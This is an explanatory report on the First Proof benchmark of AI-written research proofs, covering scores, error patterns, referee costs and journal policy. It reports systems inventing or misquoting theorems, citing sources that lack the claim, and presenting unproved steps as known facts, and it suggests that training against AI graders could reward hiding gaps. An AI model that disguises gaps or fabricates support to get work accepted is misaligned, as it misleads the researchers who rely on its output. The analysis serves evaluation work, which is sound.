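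For problem 8, the authors estimated that a sufficiently advanced system had a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and construction, and a 40–50% chance of verifying the construction clearly and correctly. None of the four systems passed. A single problem can't show that those estimates were wrong, but it suggests that even someone who knows the solution may find it hard to predict whether an AI proof will be correct.

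Similarity to published work seems to have mattered more. Richard Schwartz's problem 2 was a variation on a theorem he had already published about paper Möbius bands. He wrote that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, whereas someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published argument.

### October: a penalty for wrong answers

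The third batch allowed human solutions of up to 12 pages. First Proof ran the systems between 2 and 5 October. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to score correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1. A submission counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and a blank scored 0. If every proof scored either 1 or −1, this would be the simple penalty rule with λ = 1. Intermediate scores make answering a little more attractive, because a flawed proof that scores 0.3 doesn't count as correct but scores higher than a blank.

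First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems and the models they used. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran by itself. Two academic harnesses also used Astra. ProofCouncil combined it with models from Anthropic and Google, and MerLean used it with a second OpenAI model. Anthropic's Siege used Claude Opus 5.5. Humanize used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run.

The next table applies the simple penalty rule, assuming that every system except Siege submitted ten claimed proofs. It counts a submission as false if First Proof did not count it as correct. These scores are therefore not First Proof's own.

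| System | Submitted | Correct | Precision | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 90% | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% | 4 | −2 |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | 40% | −2 | −14 |
| Siege | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1 | −3 |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 0% | −10 | −30 |

MerLean solved one more problem than Siege but ranks below it at both penalties. The two tie at λ = 0.25, the penalty in the earlier example of a mathematician who reads every proof before using it. At any higher penalty, she should prefer Siege. MerLean also solved three fewer problems than Astra, one of the models it called, so a harness doesn't necessarily make a model more reliable.

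The reviewers thought Humanize, which came last, generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the models from the February trials.

### Did Siege gain anything by staying silent?

Siege declined problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10, yet its precision was still lower than Astra's.

Siege would not be the best choice at any penalty λ for someone who could use Astra or do without AI. Siege scores 3 − 2λ and Astra scores 7 − 3λ, so Siege's score turns negative above λ = 1.5 and Astra's above about 2.3. They tie at λ = 4 with −5 points each. Siege is ahead only above that penalty, where a user would do better with neither.

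None of this shows that abstaining was a mistake. The comparison mixes the effect of abstaining with the quality of the model, and the conditions also differed, since Astra could search the web and Siege apparently could not. It would be fairer to compare Siege's precision with what it would have been if Siege had answered every problem. Abstaining doubled its precision from 30% to 60% if all five missing answers would have been wrong, but reduced it from 80% to 60% if all five would have been right. To measure the actual effect, testers would have to make Siege record its best attempt at every problem and mark the ones it would withhold. All five problems were within reach of AI, since each was solved by at least one other system.

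The sample is also too small for the difference between 60% and 70% to mean much. If one of Siege's two failures had been correct, its precision would have been 80%, above Astra's. A system whose proofs are right 70% of the time would get three or fewer out of five right in 47% of such tests, and even a system that is right 90% of the time would do so in 8% of them.

Ten problems are enough to separate the highest and lowest scores. The Wilson interval for Humanize, which scored 0 out of 10, is 0% to 28%, well below ProofCouncil's interval of 60% to 98%.

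### Comparisons between batches, and later runs

In February, the organisers' own trials found correct proofs for only two of ten problems. OpenAI's publicly available models, used without a harness, solved five of ten in June and seven of ten in October. The human solutions also became longer, with limits of five, eight and then 12 pages. At least some of this improvement is very likely real, but the rounds aren't strictly comparable, so "from 20% to 70% in eight months" would be too precise.

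The UCLA-led team behind *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* later ran a new harness, Ansatz, on both the June and October problems and reported nine full solutions in each batch. Ansatz's own AI checker accepted the proofs, but no panel of experts had graded them, so the October result is not directly comparable to ProofCouncil's similar score. For the October batch, a second language model compared the conclusions with the published answers but did not review the proofs.

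Ansatz also had more time on the hardest problems. It solved eight of the June problems in its first pass and a ninth after the team removed the time limit. Two October problems also needed further work without the original limit. The team did both runs after First Proof had published the solutions, but blocked web access. The results may turn out to be correct, but for now they are better evidence of what an AI checker will accept than of precision as experts would measure it.

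### From hidden answers to open problems

First Proof's problems differ from open problems in ways that mostly make them easier for AI systems. They are known to have short solutions, except those for which the authors' own answer is incomplete, such as problem 3.

Four of the ten June problems also revealed the answer by asking for a proof of a stated result. On problems 1 and 8, which left the answer open, Momus tried to prove the wrong one. The referees knew the right answer, but with an open problem they would have had to find the mistake in the argument itself.

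The screening in June made the test harder than a typical collection of lemmas from a mathematician's notebook, because the organisers chose problems that several good models had failed to solve in 30 minutes. People who use these systems for routine lemmas may therefore see higher precision than First Proof found, but they are likely to get far fewer solutions to problems that specialists have failed to solve for decades. Astra solved 3% of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 Erdős problems, compared with 70% of First Proof's third batch. The Erdős test also required formal proofs and limited spending, so the difficulty of the problems may not explain the whole difference.

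The choice of problems also limits how far the results generalize. The June contributors were mostly based in the United States, and each field had only one or two problems. ProofCouncil's failure on one question about von Neumann algebras and its success on one about a random process don't show how reliable it would be on other problems in those areas.

The June and October precision figures all depend on the referees' judgment. In June the referees had two days together for work that, according to Scientific American, usually takes a journal half a year or more. Suppose a panel passes every correct proof but also one false proof in ten. If it passed 17 of 39 submissions, only about 15 would be correct, and the pooled precision would fall from 44% to about 37%. Referees can also fail a sound proof because it is too badly written to follow.

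First Proof reduced these risks by recruiting specialists in each problem's field, which was probably necessary. For example, all three referees rejected ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's false proof of problem 5, which contained an error that the editors thought a non-expert would find hard to isolate.

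## How a false proof hides its error

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof of problem 5 fails because of the difference between "everywhere" and "almost everywhere". Abouzaid and colleagues published the reasons for every verdict in First Proof's June batch, including this one. The referees rarely complained of calculation errors. More often, a proof depended on one statement that was false, unproved or irrelevant, while most of the text around it was correct.

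### A real theorem, misquoted

Problem 5 concerns a curve with fixed ends. Random noise shakes it at every point, and it gets an extra push wherever its height is zero. The question is whether more than one probability distribution over the curve's shapes can stay the same as time passes. ChatGPT correctly proved that at least one such distribution exists, which was already known. To show that there is only one, it cited a published result that holds for almost every starting shape and used it as if it held for every one.

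In mathematics, "almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero. For example, almost every number between 0 and 1 is irrational, but 1/2 is rational. In problem 5, the exceptions have probability zero under the distribution that ChatGPT had already found. A second distribution could consist entirely of those exceptional shapes, so the weaker result leaves open the possibility that the proof had to exclude. ChatGPT itself called the stronger property the "key point".

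### Invented theorems and definitions

Problem 4 is about mapping one four-dimensional box onto another without enlarging any two-dimensional area. The task is to prove that this restricts the side lengths of the boxes. ChatGPT began with a "Quoted Theorem", which it attributed to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, the geometer who set the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper, though real, contains no such statement. The invented theorem was essentially equivalent to the problem, so the rest of the proof followed at once.

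This kind of error is easy to miss because readers are used to trusting published results. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) point out that mathematicians refer to such results, sometimes without checking the proofs, and so rely on a form of testimony. A reader who trusts Guth's work has good reason to accept a theorem from his paper. If an AI wrote the proof that cites the theorem, she also has to open the paper and check that the theorem is there.

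Momus, Princeton's harness, invented a definition in its answer to Problem 10, which asks for a proof that certain algebras are "properly proximal", a technical property from the theory of von Neumann algebras. One referee called the definition plainly wrong, and the paper Momus cited appeared before anyone had defined the property for algebras of this generality. Even flawless reasoning from that definition would have proved a theorem about a different property, just as a proof that defines "prime" as "odd" can show only that a number is odd.

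A proof can also fail because it relies on a claim that is probably true but that the cited sources don't prove. In its attempt at problem 8, ProofCouncil presented a crucial claim as a known fact and cited two sources. One proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. After spending a long time on the claim, the referees thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, so the board rejected the proof.

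### Problem 3, step by step

The two false proofs of problem 3 show how much of a failed proof can be right. Toss m biased coins, each of which lands heads with probability p. Give the coins weights w₁, …, wₘ that are zero or more and add up to 1, and let S be the total weight of the coins that land heads. On average S equals p. The question is for which values of p the inequality

Pr[S ≥ p] ≥ p

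holds however the weights are chosen.

With two equally weighted coins and p between 1/2 and 1, S reaches p only if both coins land heads. This has probability p², which is less than p, so the inequality fails. With three equally weighted coins and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two heads are needed, and the probability is 3p² − 2p³. This is less than p by p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive in that range. At p = 0.4, the probability is 35.2%, but the inequality requires at least 40%.

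The inequality holds at p = 1/2. Swapping heads and tails turns S into 1 − S without changing the probabilities, and at least one of S and 1 − S is always 1/2 or more. The cases p = 0 and p = 1 are immediate. That leaves the values from 0 to 1/3, where a proof has to cover every choice of weights. Testing examples can't do this. At p = 0.3, four equally weighted coins give a chance of 34.8%, which is enough, but infinitely many other weightings remain.

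The UCLA harness and ChatGPT both tried to cover this range with two lemmas. ChatGPT's first lemma compares a weighted sum with an average of equally weighted coins, which reduces the problem to equal weights. Its second lemma estimates the chance that such an average reaches its mean. If both lemmas hold, the inequality follows for every p up to 1/3. The referees found this deduction straightforward and apparently correct.

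Neither system proved its lemmas, and both attributed them to published sources that don't seem to contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA harness's comparison lemma. This invalidates the proof, but it doesn't show that the inequality itself fails for any p up to 1/3.

ChatGPT presented its comparison lemma as a known result, but the lemma is very close to Csóka's conjecture, which nobody has proved. The referees noted that relaxing the lemma's strict inequality to allow equality would give a form of the conjecture.

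The proof put all the difficulty of the problem into its lemmas. A reader could check the coin calculations and the deduction from the lemmas line by line and find nothing wrong, because those parts show only that the answer follows if the lemmas are true.

Someone who knew the field would have had another reason for suspicion. The human authors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, connected the inequality to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old and only partly resolved. It states that if n numbers have a sum of at least zero, and n is at least 4k, then at least C(n − 1, k − 1) of the groups of k numbers also have a sum of at least zero. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Among eight such numbers, for example, at least seven pairs should have a sum of at least zero. Milojević and Sudakov suspect that proving their inequality for every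 p up to 1/3 may be about as hard as fully resolving the conjecture. Two short proofs of the whole range were therefore implausible, but neither submission mentioned the connection.

### Proving something other than what was asked

A system can also set out to prove the wrong answer. Problem 1 asks whether a structure with certain properties exists, and problem 8 asks whether a certain symmetry of a geometric object can be extended. The answer to both is yes, but Momus tried to prove that it was no. On problem 1, it also added an unnecessary hypothesis and spent most of its argument verifying it.

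Momus's mistakes don't reflect a general tendency to argue for the wrong side. Four of the June problems had a yes-or-no answer, and systems argued for the wrong answer in only two of the 16 submissions on them. On problem 7, where the answer is no, all four systems found a counterexample. The human authors had spent two or three hours trying to prove that the objects in question always had a certain property before they found one that didn't.

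First Proof never asked a system to prove a false statement, so its results can't show how often these systems would "prove" one. A direct test would be to change true theorems just enough to make them false, then ask the systems to prove them. The result would matter for open problems because a mathematician who asks for a proof of a conjecture can't be sure that the conjecture is true.

The UCLA harness made a less obvious substitution on problem 4. It proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts and makes no progress toward the one the problem asked for. It also derived an intermediate estimate that appears in the human solution, but never used it. To find this fault, a reader has to compare the theorem proved with the original question, because checking whether each step follows from the last would not expose it.

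### Detail in the wrong places

Abouzaid and colleagues write that, according to the referee reports, the systems repeatedly handled routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Sometimes they asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and sometimes they cited papers that didn't contain it.

The referees found the writing in ChatGPT's attempt at problem 8 generally lucid, but the attempt dwelt on easy material and then covered the most crucial step in one vague paragraph. That paragraph relied on standard arguments that were insufficient and cited several important books and papers that had no bearing on the claim. On problem 6, Momus divided the proof into cases, solved an easy one, and finished with an unjustified claim. The referees found no mathematical error before that claim.

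A false proof can survive a partial check. Suppose a proof has 40 steps and only one is false. Someone who checks ten steps at random has a 75% chance of missing it. If she skips a step that cites famous mathematicians because it looks safe, she may miss the error every time. It is better to find the hardest step first and see how much of the text is devoted to it, but someone outside the field may not know which step that is.

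A reader can catch some errors without understanding the whole argument. On problem 4, Momus stated two false inequalities on its first page. Doubling the dimensions of both boxes multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so the inequalities can't hold for boxes of every size. This kind of check doesn't reveal the misquoted theorem in problem 5.

### Why style is a poor guide

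In these cases, clarity was a poor guide to correctness. ChatGPT's attempt at problem 8 was readable but lacked its main step. The UCLA harness's proof of problem 6 was correct and complete, though one referee found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". The same harness's solution to problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. One referee judged this solution the worst written of the four, and the reviewers agreed that it fell short of publication standards, but they judged the mathematics correct once they took "admissible" to mean the condition in the problem statement.

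Length is no better a guide. Both of those UCLA proofs passed, but the extra text didn't make them more correct. The harness's solution to problem 9, which also passed, included an explanation that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Its failed attempt at problem 4 was also verbose, with proofs of many trivial facts. A model can add correct routine algebra to almost any argument, so a page of it is little evidence that the difficult step is sound.

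The same difficulty arises with more important results. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes AI companies' papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds". One of them presents OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians might have given up on this paper if they had judged it by readability alone, but they have kept trying to follow it because it came with a Lean proof.

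A missing citation should be interpreted differently from a wrong one, because a proof that omits a citation can still be correct. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 2 followed parts of Richard Schwartz's published argument line by line and reused its labels without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected the proof immediately for this, and Scientific American quotes the First Proof organiser Lauren Williams comparing such omissions to plagiarism. But the mathematics was correct, possibly because ProofCouncil had such a good argument to follow.

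Wrong citations were a worse sign. Some were of works that don't support the claim, and others were of results that don't exist. The referees found wrong citations in all seven false proofs by ChatGPT and ProofCouncil, but in only two of those systems' 11 passing proofs. The sample is small, and both systems used the same OpenAI model. The referees also found no serious citation faults in two failed proofs by the UCLA harness, on problems 8 and 10. A wrong citation is therefore a good reason to distrust a proof, but accurate citations are only weak evidence that it is correct.

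Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that every system had instructions to cite carefully, but these faults still occurred. ChatGPT's prompt asked for a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement. An invented theorem with a proposition number looks like a careful citation but provides no support for the statement.

### Human proofs also contain errors

Published mathematics also contains false statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated 50 theorems from one of the field's leading journals into formal language, used AI models to look for discrepancies, and reviewed the findings by hand. It concluded that seven of the 50 papers had left out an assumption, which made the theorem false as written. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial.

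Omitting a trivial assumption is a milder fault than most of those in the June batch, because an author can usually repair the theorem by adding a few words. That would not repair the UCLA harness's solution to problem 3, which has no argument for p below 1/3 without the false lemma.

Errors are also common outside pure mathematics. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to search published AI papers for objective mistakes and found an average of 4.7 per paper. Mathematical mistakes, including wrong formulas and logical flaws in proofs, made up 54% of them. The count depends on the model's accuracy, and a typical AI paper differs greatly from one in pure mathematics. According to Ward (2026), in *Proofreader*, errors survive in published proofs because reviewers are few and have limited time.

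None of this shows whether humans or AI systems make more errors on the same problems. First Proof can't answer this question because it did not grade the human solutions as a competing entry. An expert referee read each human solution before the June test, and the authors revised some in response.

The early record of OpenAI's October release is similarly hard to interpret. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones four days after the company released results on 372 problems. They describe repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. Experts could not have read most of the proofs in four days, so these counts include only some of the errors.

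### What had changed by October

First Proof reported that the leading models were citing the literature substantially better by its third batch, in October 2026. The referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's ten. In June, they had found no citation problem in only one of ChatGPT's ten solutions and three of ProofCouncil's nine. The comparison is rough because the problems and the grading scheme had changed.

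More than half of Astra's solutions still had inadequate citations, even though seven of the ten were correct. First Proof's summary of the results doesn't separate missing credit from invented or misquoted theorems, so the improvement could be mostly in missing credit, which is the less dangerous fault.

Exposition remained weak. About a third of ProofCouncil's ten solutions received a negative average score for exposition. Nine of the ten were correct, so at least some of the poorly written ones were too. Serious mathematical errors also remained, especially in Humanize's submissions.

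### Possible explanations

A system is most likely to fail at the hardest step, so the gap will usually be there. That doesn't explain why the system fails to point the gap out. The ProofCouncil harness disclosed a gap in one proof but concealed one in another. On problem 4, it made some progress, reduced the rest to an unproved inequality, and stated very clearly that it had not established the main result. On problem 8, it presented an unproved claim as a fact from the literature.

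Training that rewards a model whenever its final answer is right might contribute, because the reward does not discourage bad arguments for right answers. Dekoninck and colleagues measured a gap between correct answers and correct proofs that fits this hypothesis, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training.

Training might also teach models to hide gaps in their proofs. If an AI grader usually notices an admitted gap but often accepts "by standard arguments" with an impressive citation, training against that grader would reward hiding gaps. A harness that keeps revising a proof until an AI checker accepts it could have the same effect without any training, because it stops at the first accepted version, whether that version fixes the gap or hides it. The June results are consistent with both explanations but don't test either.

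ChatGPT's prompt demanded a complete proof, which may also help explain why ChatGPT never presented a result as partial, unlike the two harnesses that relied mainly on the same model. This comparison is only suggestive, because the harnesses differed from ChatGPT in much more than their prompts. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a similar prompt for OpenAI's October results, which told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

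Such pressure may also produce correct proofs. Scientific American reports that a basic language model often responds to an unsolved problem by saying it is too hard or by making something up. Developers therefore use other models to check its work and push it to keep trying. A prompt that permits failure might reduce false proofs but also make the system give up on problems it could have solved. Testers could check this by giving the same model the same problems under both prompts and counting both correct and false proofs.

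## Why expert checking is slow and what false proofs cost

Finding a gap at the hardest step of a proof usually takes someone who knows which step is hardest. OpenAI concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on First Proof's February problems is hard to establish without expert review. The human proofs of those problems ran to about five pages or less, but checking a proof of that length takes much more work than reading it.

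### What a referee does

An expert checker first has to understand the statement. Problem 7 in First Proof's June batch defines a new kind of geometric object, and the task is to determine whether it can always be shrunk to a point. Its author, Sucharit Sarkar, wrote that the challenge was understanding the definition, and that the object's properties are fairly easy to deduce after that.

Next she looks for the decisive step. Tao points out that the parts human authors found difficult usually keep some "natural friction", such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which shows the reader where to slow down. An AI-written proof can be so smooth that the routine and difficult steps look equally easy. For example, ProofCouncil's essentially flawless proof of problem 5 depends on its first lemma, but the referees complained that ProofCouncil didn't explain why the lemma was important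 before proving it.

The expert then has to look up each cited result and check that it applies. Careless citation slows this down even when the proof is right. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 9 listed the correct papers in its bibliography but never cited them in the text, where it called some recent results "standard". ChatGPT's solution to the same problem cited a real theorem but did not properly indicate where in the paper it appears.

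Trying to break the proof can be much quicker. A counterexample to a key lemma settles the matter, as it did for the UCLA harness's solution to problem 3. Failing to find one shows very little, and the referee may then have to do research herself to find the missing argument. One step in the UCLA harness's solution to problem 2 seemed unclear until further analysis showed that it follows from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8 was much harder to settle. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the referees came up with some ideas for proving a "fact" that the attempt had left unproved. They also debated whether the attempt needed major revisions or deserved rejection.

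Finally, she has to decide whether a gap can be repaired. First Proof's rule is that nobody should need to review the correction of a minor flaw, so the rule is partly a test of how much work remains. A major revision requires somebody to write the repair and somebody else to check it. One reviewer thought ProofCouncil's approach to problem 10 was correct, but estimated that an expert would need between two days and perhaps a week to rewrite the solution and fix all its issues.

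*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes a more lenient policy than First Proof's rule. It treats a gap as minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has verified a reason why the route fails. A gap can be minor even if the missing argument is difficult. This policy saves the grader a lot of time, but anyone who wants to use the theorem still has to fill the gap. It also gives a system a higher measured precision than First Proof's rule would, so precision figures from graders with different rules aren't comparable.

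### Why a short proof can take days

Few people can check these proofs. One reviewer said that only the few experts in the area could understand ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10. First Proof asked the problem authors to suggest referees and still needed several rounds of invitations to confirm three for each problem.

A shortage of checkers can also limit what researchers publish. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to attack open problems in Banach space theory. They kept to this field because someone who knew its definitions and literature had to check the output. For one problem the model produced two quite different proofs, but the paper includes only the first because the second has not yet been checked as thoroughly by hand. Acuaviva and Acuaviva name verification, rather than proof generation, as one of the project's main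 bottlenecks.

A lemma on its own is also harder to test than one inside a paper. An author who uses a false lemma repeatedly may eventually notice that it contradicts a known theorem or one of her own examples. A referee who receives only the lemma and its proof would have to work out the lemma's consequences herself to find such a contradiction.

The author's record normally helps with checking as well. In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), the number theorist Alex Kontorovich lists other signals that readers of human papers use, including the quality of the exposition and the handling of edge cases. He also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who feels "far less motivated" to read an AI-written paper properly because its author aimed at plausibility and did not necessarily believe the result.

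The signals that readers learned to rely on in human papers may not work for AI proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared five runs across three models with human proofs and found that the AI runs resembled each other in their citations almost twice as much as they resembled the human proofs. The difference was more likely to appear on propositions with more complex proofs. These results show that AI proofs differ systematically from the ones on which referees trained their judgement, but not that the difference misleads referees.

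A referee can ask a human author why a lemma is true. If a model wrote the proof, she can ask the model, but its reply is more AI-written mathematics that she has to check, and the person who submitted the proof may not be able to help. Tao reports that sites such as the Erdős problems database already contain dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to verify and vouch for them. Several of the submitters said they weren't qualified to do so.

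### Measuring the time

First Proof's June batch gives a rough measure of how long expert checking takes. Thirty referees met for two days to judge 39 submissions. That is 60 person-days, so each submission took at most about 1.5 person-days at the meeting. Each had two or three reports, so each report took at most about half to three-quarters of a person-day. Grading continued for three days after the meeting, so the total time was probably somewhat higher.

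A mathematician with an open problem would probably need longer than First Proof's referees for a comparable check. The referees were specialists who each read several answers to the same problem, so they had to learn the statement only once. They could ask each other for clarification and compare an answer with the human solution, and they didn't have to repair the proofs they judged. However, a mathematician who trusts her own judgement needs only one report.

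Organisers who receive more submissions have to accept weaker checks. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a number theory competition held in July and August 2026, with eight hidden-answer problems and two open conjectures. The competition attracted 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. Because time and money were short, only one human evaluator judged each part of a submission, with help from AI tools.

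Of the 137 written proofs for the eight hidden-answer problems, the evaluators judged 54 (39%) correct. Checking all 137 at First Proof's rate of 1.5 person-days each would have taken more than 200 person-days. The 39% is therefore less certain than a figure based on two or three specialist reports per proof would be.

### Cheap proofs, expensive checks

Writing the proofs costs very little by comparison. The table gives the computing bills for six of the entries in First Proof's second and third batches.

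| System | Batch | Cost | Correct proofs | Cost per correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | June | $117 | 5 | $23 |
| ProofCouncil | June | $3,186 | 6 | $531 |
| UCLA harness | June | $4,799 | 5 | $960 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | $36 | 7 | $5 |
| ProofCouncil | October | $1,888 | 9 | $210 |
| Humanize | October | about $2,000 | 0 | none correct |

ProofCouncil's June bill leaves out problem 6, on which it submitted nothing.

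ChatGPT spent 5.8 hours on the nine June problems for which First Proof logged its time, or about 39 minutes each. Checking a proof took 1.5 person-days, or 12 hours assuming an eight-hour day, which is roughly 18 times as long as writing it took.

The cost of running OpenAI's model by itself fell by more than two-thirds between June and October, but the time reviewers spent on each answer hardly changed. According to First Proof, 30 reviewers again met for two days in October to judge at most 45 answers, or at least 1.3 person-days per answer. Both meetings had a fixed length, so these figures don't show whether reviewers had become faster, but they were clearly still needed despite progress in AI.

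The imbalance is much larger for the results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) puts the average computing needed for a solution at about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. Mathematicians will probably need years to work out exactly what the company has achieved.

Only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with code that guarantees their logic. Even if the other 245 had proofs as short as First Proof's, checking them at 1.5 person-days each would take almost 370 person-days. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, so the real figure must be far higher. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that proofs without a formal check may contain errors.

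### What one correct proof costs

Let C be the cost of checking one claimed proof, and let p be the precision, the share of claimed proofs that are correct. Checking n proofs costs nC and finds about np correct ones. The cost of checking per correct proof is therefore

nC / np = C / p.

If checking one proof takes 1.5 person-days (C = 1.5), then at June's pooled precision of 44%, experts spend 3.4 person-days for each correct proof they find, including 1.9 on false proofs. At a precision of 90%, like ProofCouncil's in October, the total falls to about 1.7 person-days, including less than 0.2 on false proofs.

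Raising precision saves the most checking time when precision is low. Going from 10% to 20% saves 7.5 person-days per correct proof, whereas going from 90% to 100% saves only about 80 minutes. If somebody reads every proof, the checking time per correct proof can't fall below C, the time needed to check one proof.

Whether to check a proof depends on V, the value of a correct proof. As with the penalty rule, checking is worthwhile on average only when pV > C. If a correct proof would save a mathematician ten days, she would gain time on average by checking proofs from either the 44% system or the 90% one. If it would save her only three days, the threshold is 50%, so she would lose time on average by checking proofs from the 44% system but still gain time with the 90% one.

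For some experts, checking proofs might not save time at any level of precision. One referee noted that somebody sufficiently versed in the relevant work could have solved problem 1 in a few hours. Such a person would lose time by spending 1.5 days checking a proof, even if it were certain to be correct.

The formula assumes that false proofs take as long to check as correct ones, but this varies a lot. Momus's attempt at problem 4 contained two false inequalities on its first page, while ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8 kept its referees busy for much longer. If correct proofs cost C₁ to check and false ones C₂, each correct proof costs

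C₁ + C₂ × (1 − p)/p.

Suppose a system's precision is 44% and a correct proof takes C₁ = 1.5 days to check. If each false proof takes a tenth of a day to check, experts spend about 1.6 days for each correct proof they obtain. If each false proof takes three days, they spend about 5.3. Experts can therefore spend more time per correct proof when a system's errors become harder to find, even if its precision hasn't changed.

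A system that costs more to run can still be cheaper overall if it saves enough expert checking time. ProofCouncil's October run cost over 50 times as much as Astra's. Per correct proof, it cost about $205 more in computing but saved almost half a person-day of checking (1.5/0.7 − 1.5/0.9). ProofCouncil was therefore cheaper overall if a day of expert time is worth more than about $430. This calculation takes the scores of nine and seven out of ten at face value, although such a small test gives only a rough estimate of each system's reliability.

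### Costs outside the formula

The formula covers only the person who checks the proof. If a false proof passes, everyone who builds on it may lose work, and they may not find out for years.

A false claim to have solved a problem could also discourage people from working on it. After OpenAI's September announcement about the Navier–Stokes problem, 28 Fields Medal winners published an open letter warning that using open problems to test AI models could close lines of inquiry too early, without producing new techniques or understanding. Their concern applies even to correct solutions, but a false proof that people believe might close a line of inquiry while leaving the problem unsolved.

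False proofs can also keep correct ones from being read. When experts can't tell which submissions deserve their time, they may ignore them all. Some of the unread submissions on the Erdős problems site may be correct.

Journals depend on the same experts. Tao expects AI-generated proofs to overwhelm volunteer peer review, which he notes was already under strain before modern AI. Acuaviva and Acuaviva share this worry and argue that referees shouldn't have to clean up unclear AI arguments or find basic gaps that the authors could have found themselves. These are predictions by people with relevant experience, but neither paper measures how many extra submissions journals have received.

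### Making authors do more of the work

Most of the proposed responses shift the work of checking back towards whoever submits the proof. Tao recommends the Leiden Declaration of June 2026 as a starting point. Under its 23 recommendations, which the International Mathematical Union backs, authors should disclose the tools they used, give precise and complete references, and supply formal proofs where feasible. According to the declaration, many journals, publishers and professional organisations already have guidelines on disclosure.

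Precise references directly reduce the referee's work. Disclosing AI use is more complicated because it may put authors at a disadvantage. Acuaviva and Acuaviva warn that if mathematicians automatically value AI-assisted theorems less, and hidden AI use remains hard to detect, authors who disclose it will lose out to those who hide it. They would prefer to judge a theorem by its content while requiring authors to explain how they found it and take responsibility for its correctness.

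Tao suggests a stricter rule, that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. This would give referees somebody to question. It would also exclude most of the proofs whose submitters can't vouch for them, including some that are correct. Tao accepts this, and would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete even if a computer had verified it.

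For sites that collect AI-generated attempts, Acuaviva and Acuaviva recommend clearly labelling unverified material and recording every correction. OpenAI's October release included a procedure for revising and citing its papers, and the company has promised to fund conferences on the results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study. The group has not endorsed the findings, so its involvement is not evidence that the proofs have been checked.

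### What if 99 papers in 100 were correct?

Kontorovich argues that better AI won't remove the need for checking. He imagines a system that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the flawed one and might still miss a subtle error. In his view, even 99.999% accuracy would not be enough, because any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable for mathematics.

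The C/p formula supports part of this. At 99% precision, checking takes 1.01C per correct paper, so false papers add only about 1% to the effort. Nearly all the effort goes into reading correct papers, and further gains in precision can't reduce it.

But a mathematician doesn't always need to check. Suppose that relying on a false paper would cost her L. Using a paper unread then costs her (1 − p)L on average, while checking costs C, so she should skip the check when

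L < C / (1 − p).

If C is 1.5 days, she can risk up to 150 days of work on an unread paper at 99% precision, and up to 15,000 days at 99.99%. At 44%, the limit is less than three days. Higher precision is therefore very useful, and Kontorovich's claim that any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable is too strong.

His argument is more convincing for results that many others will depend on. If a theorem relies on 100 unread papers, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is about 37%. The potential loss also grows with every person who uses the theorem. Somebody should therefore check the important results, but one careful check can serve everyone.

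The mathematician also has to know that the precision is 99%. A system would need 381 correct proofs in a row before the lower limit of the Wilson interval reached 99%. Checking them would take about 570 person-days, at 1.5 person-days each. Even then, the record might not apply to a different field or a new version of the model.

Kontorovich accepts that human papers contain errors too, and allows that 99% accuracy might be better than the published literature. But he argues that readers have learned which human papers to trust, and would have no such clues for sorting 100 papers a day from one source. That is plausible, but he gives no error rate for the human papers that readers trust. The usual clues can also mislead. One entrant in the Ramanujan Challenge had no higher mathematical education, yet the evaluators found this person's solution to one problem simpler than the organisers'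 own.

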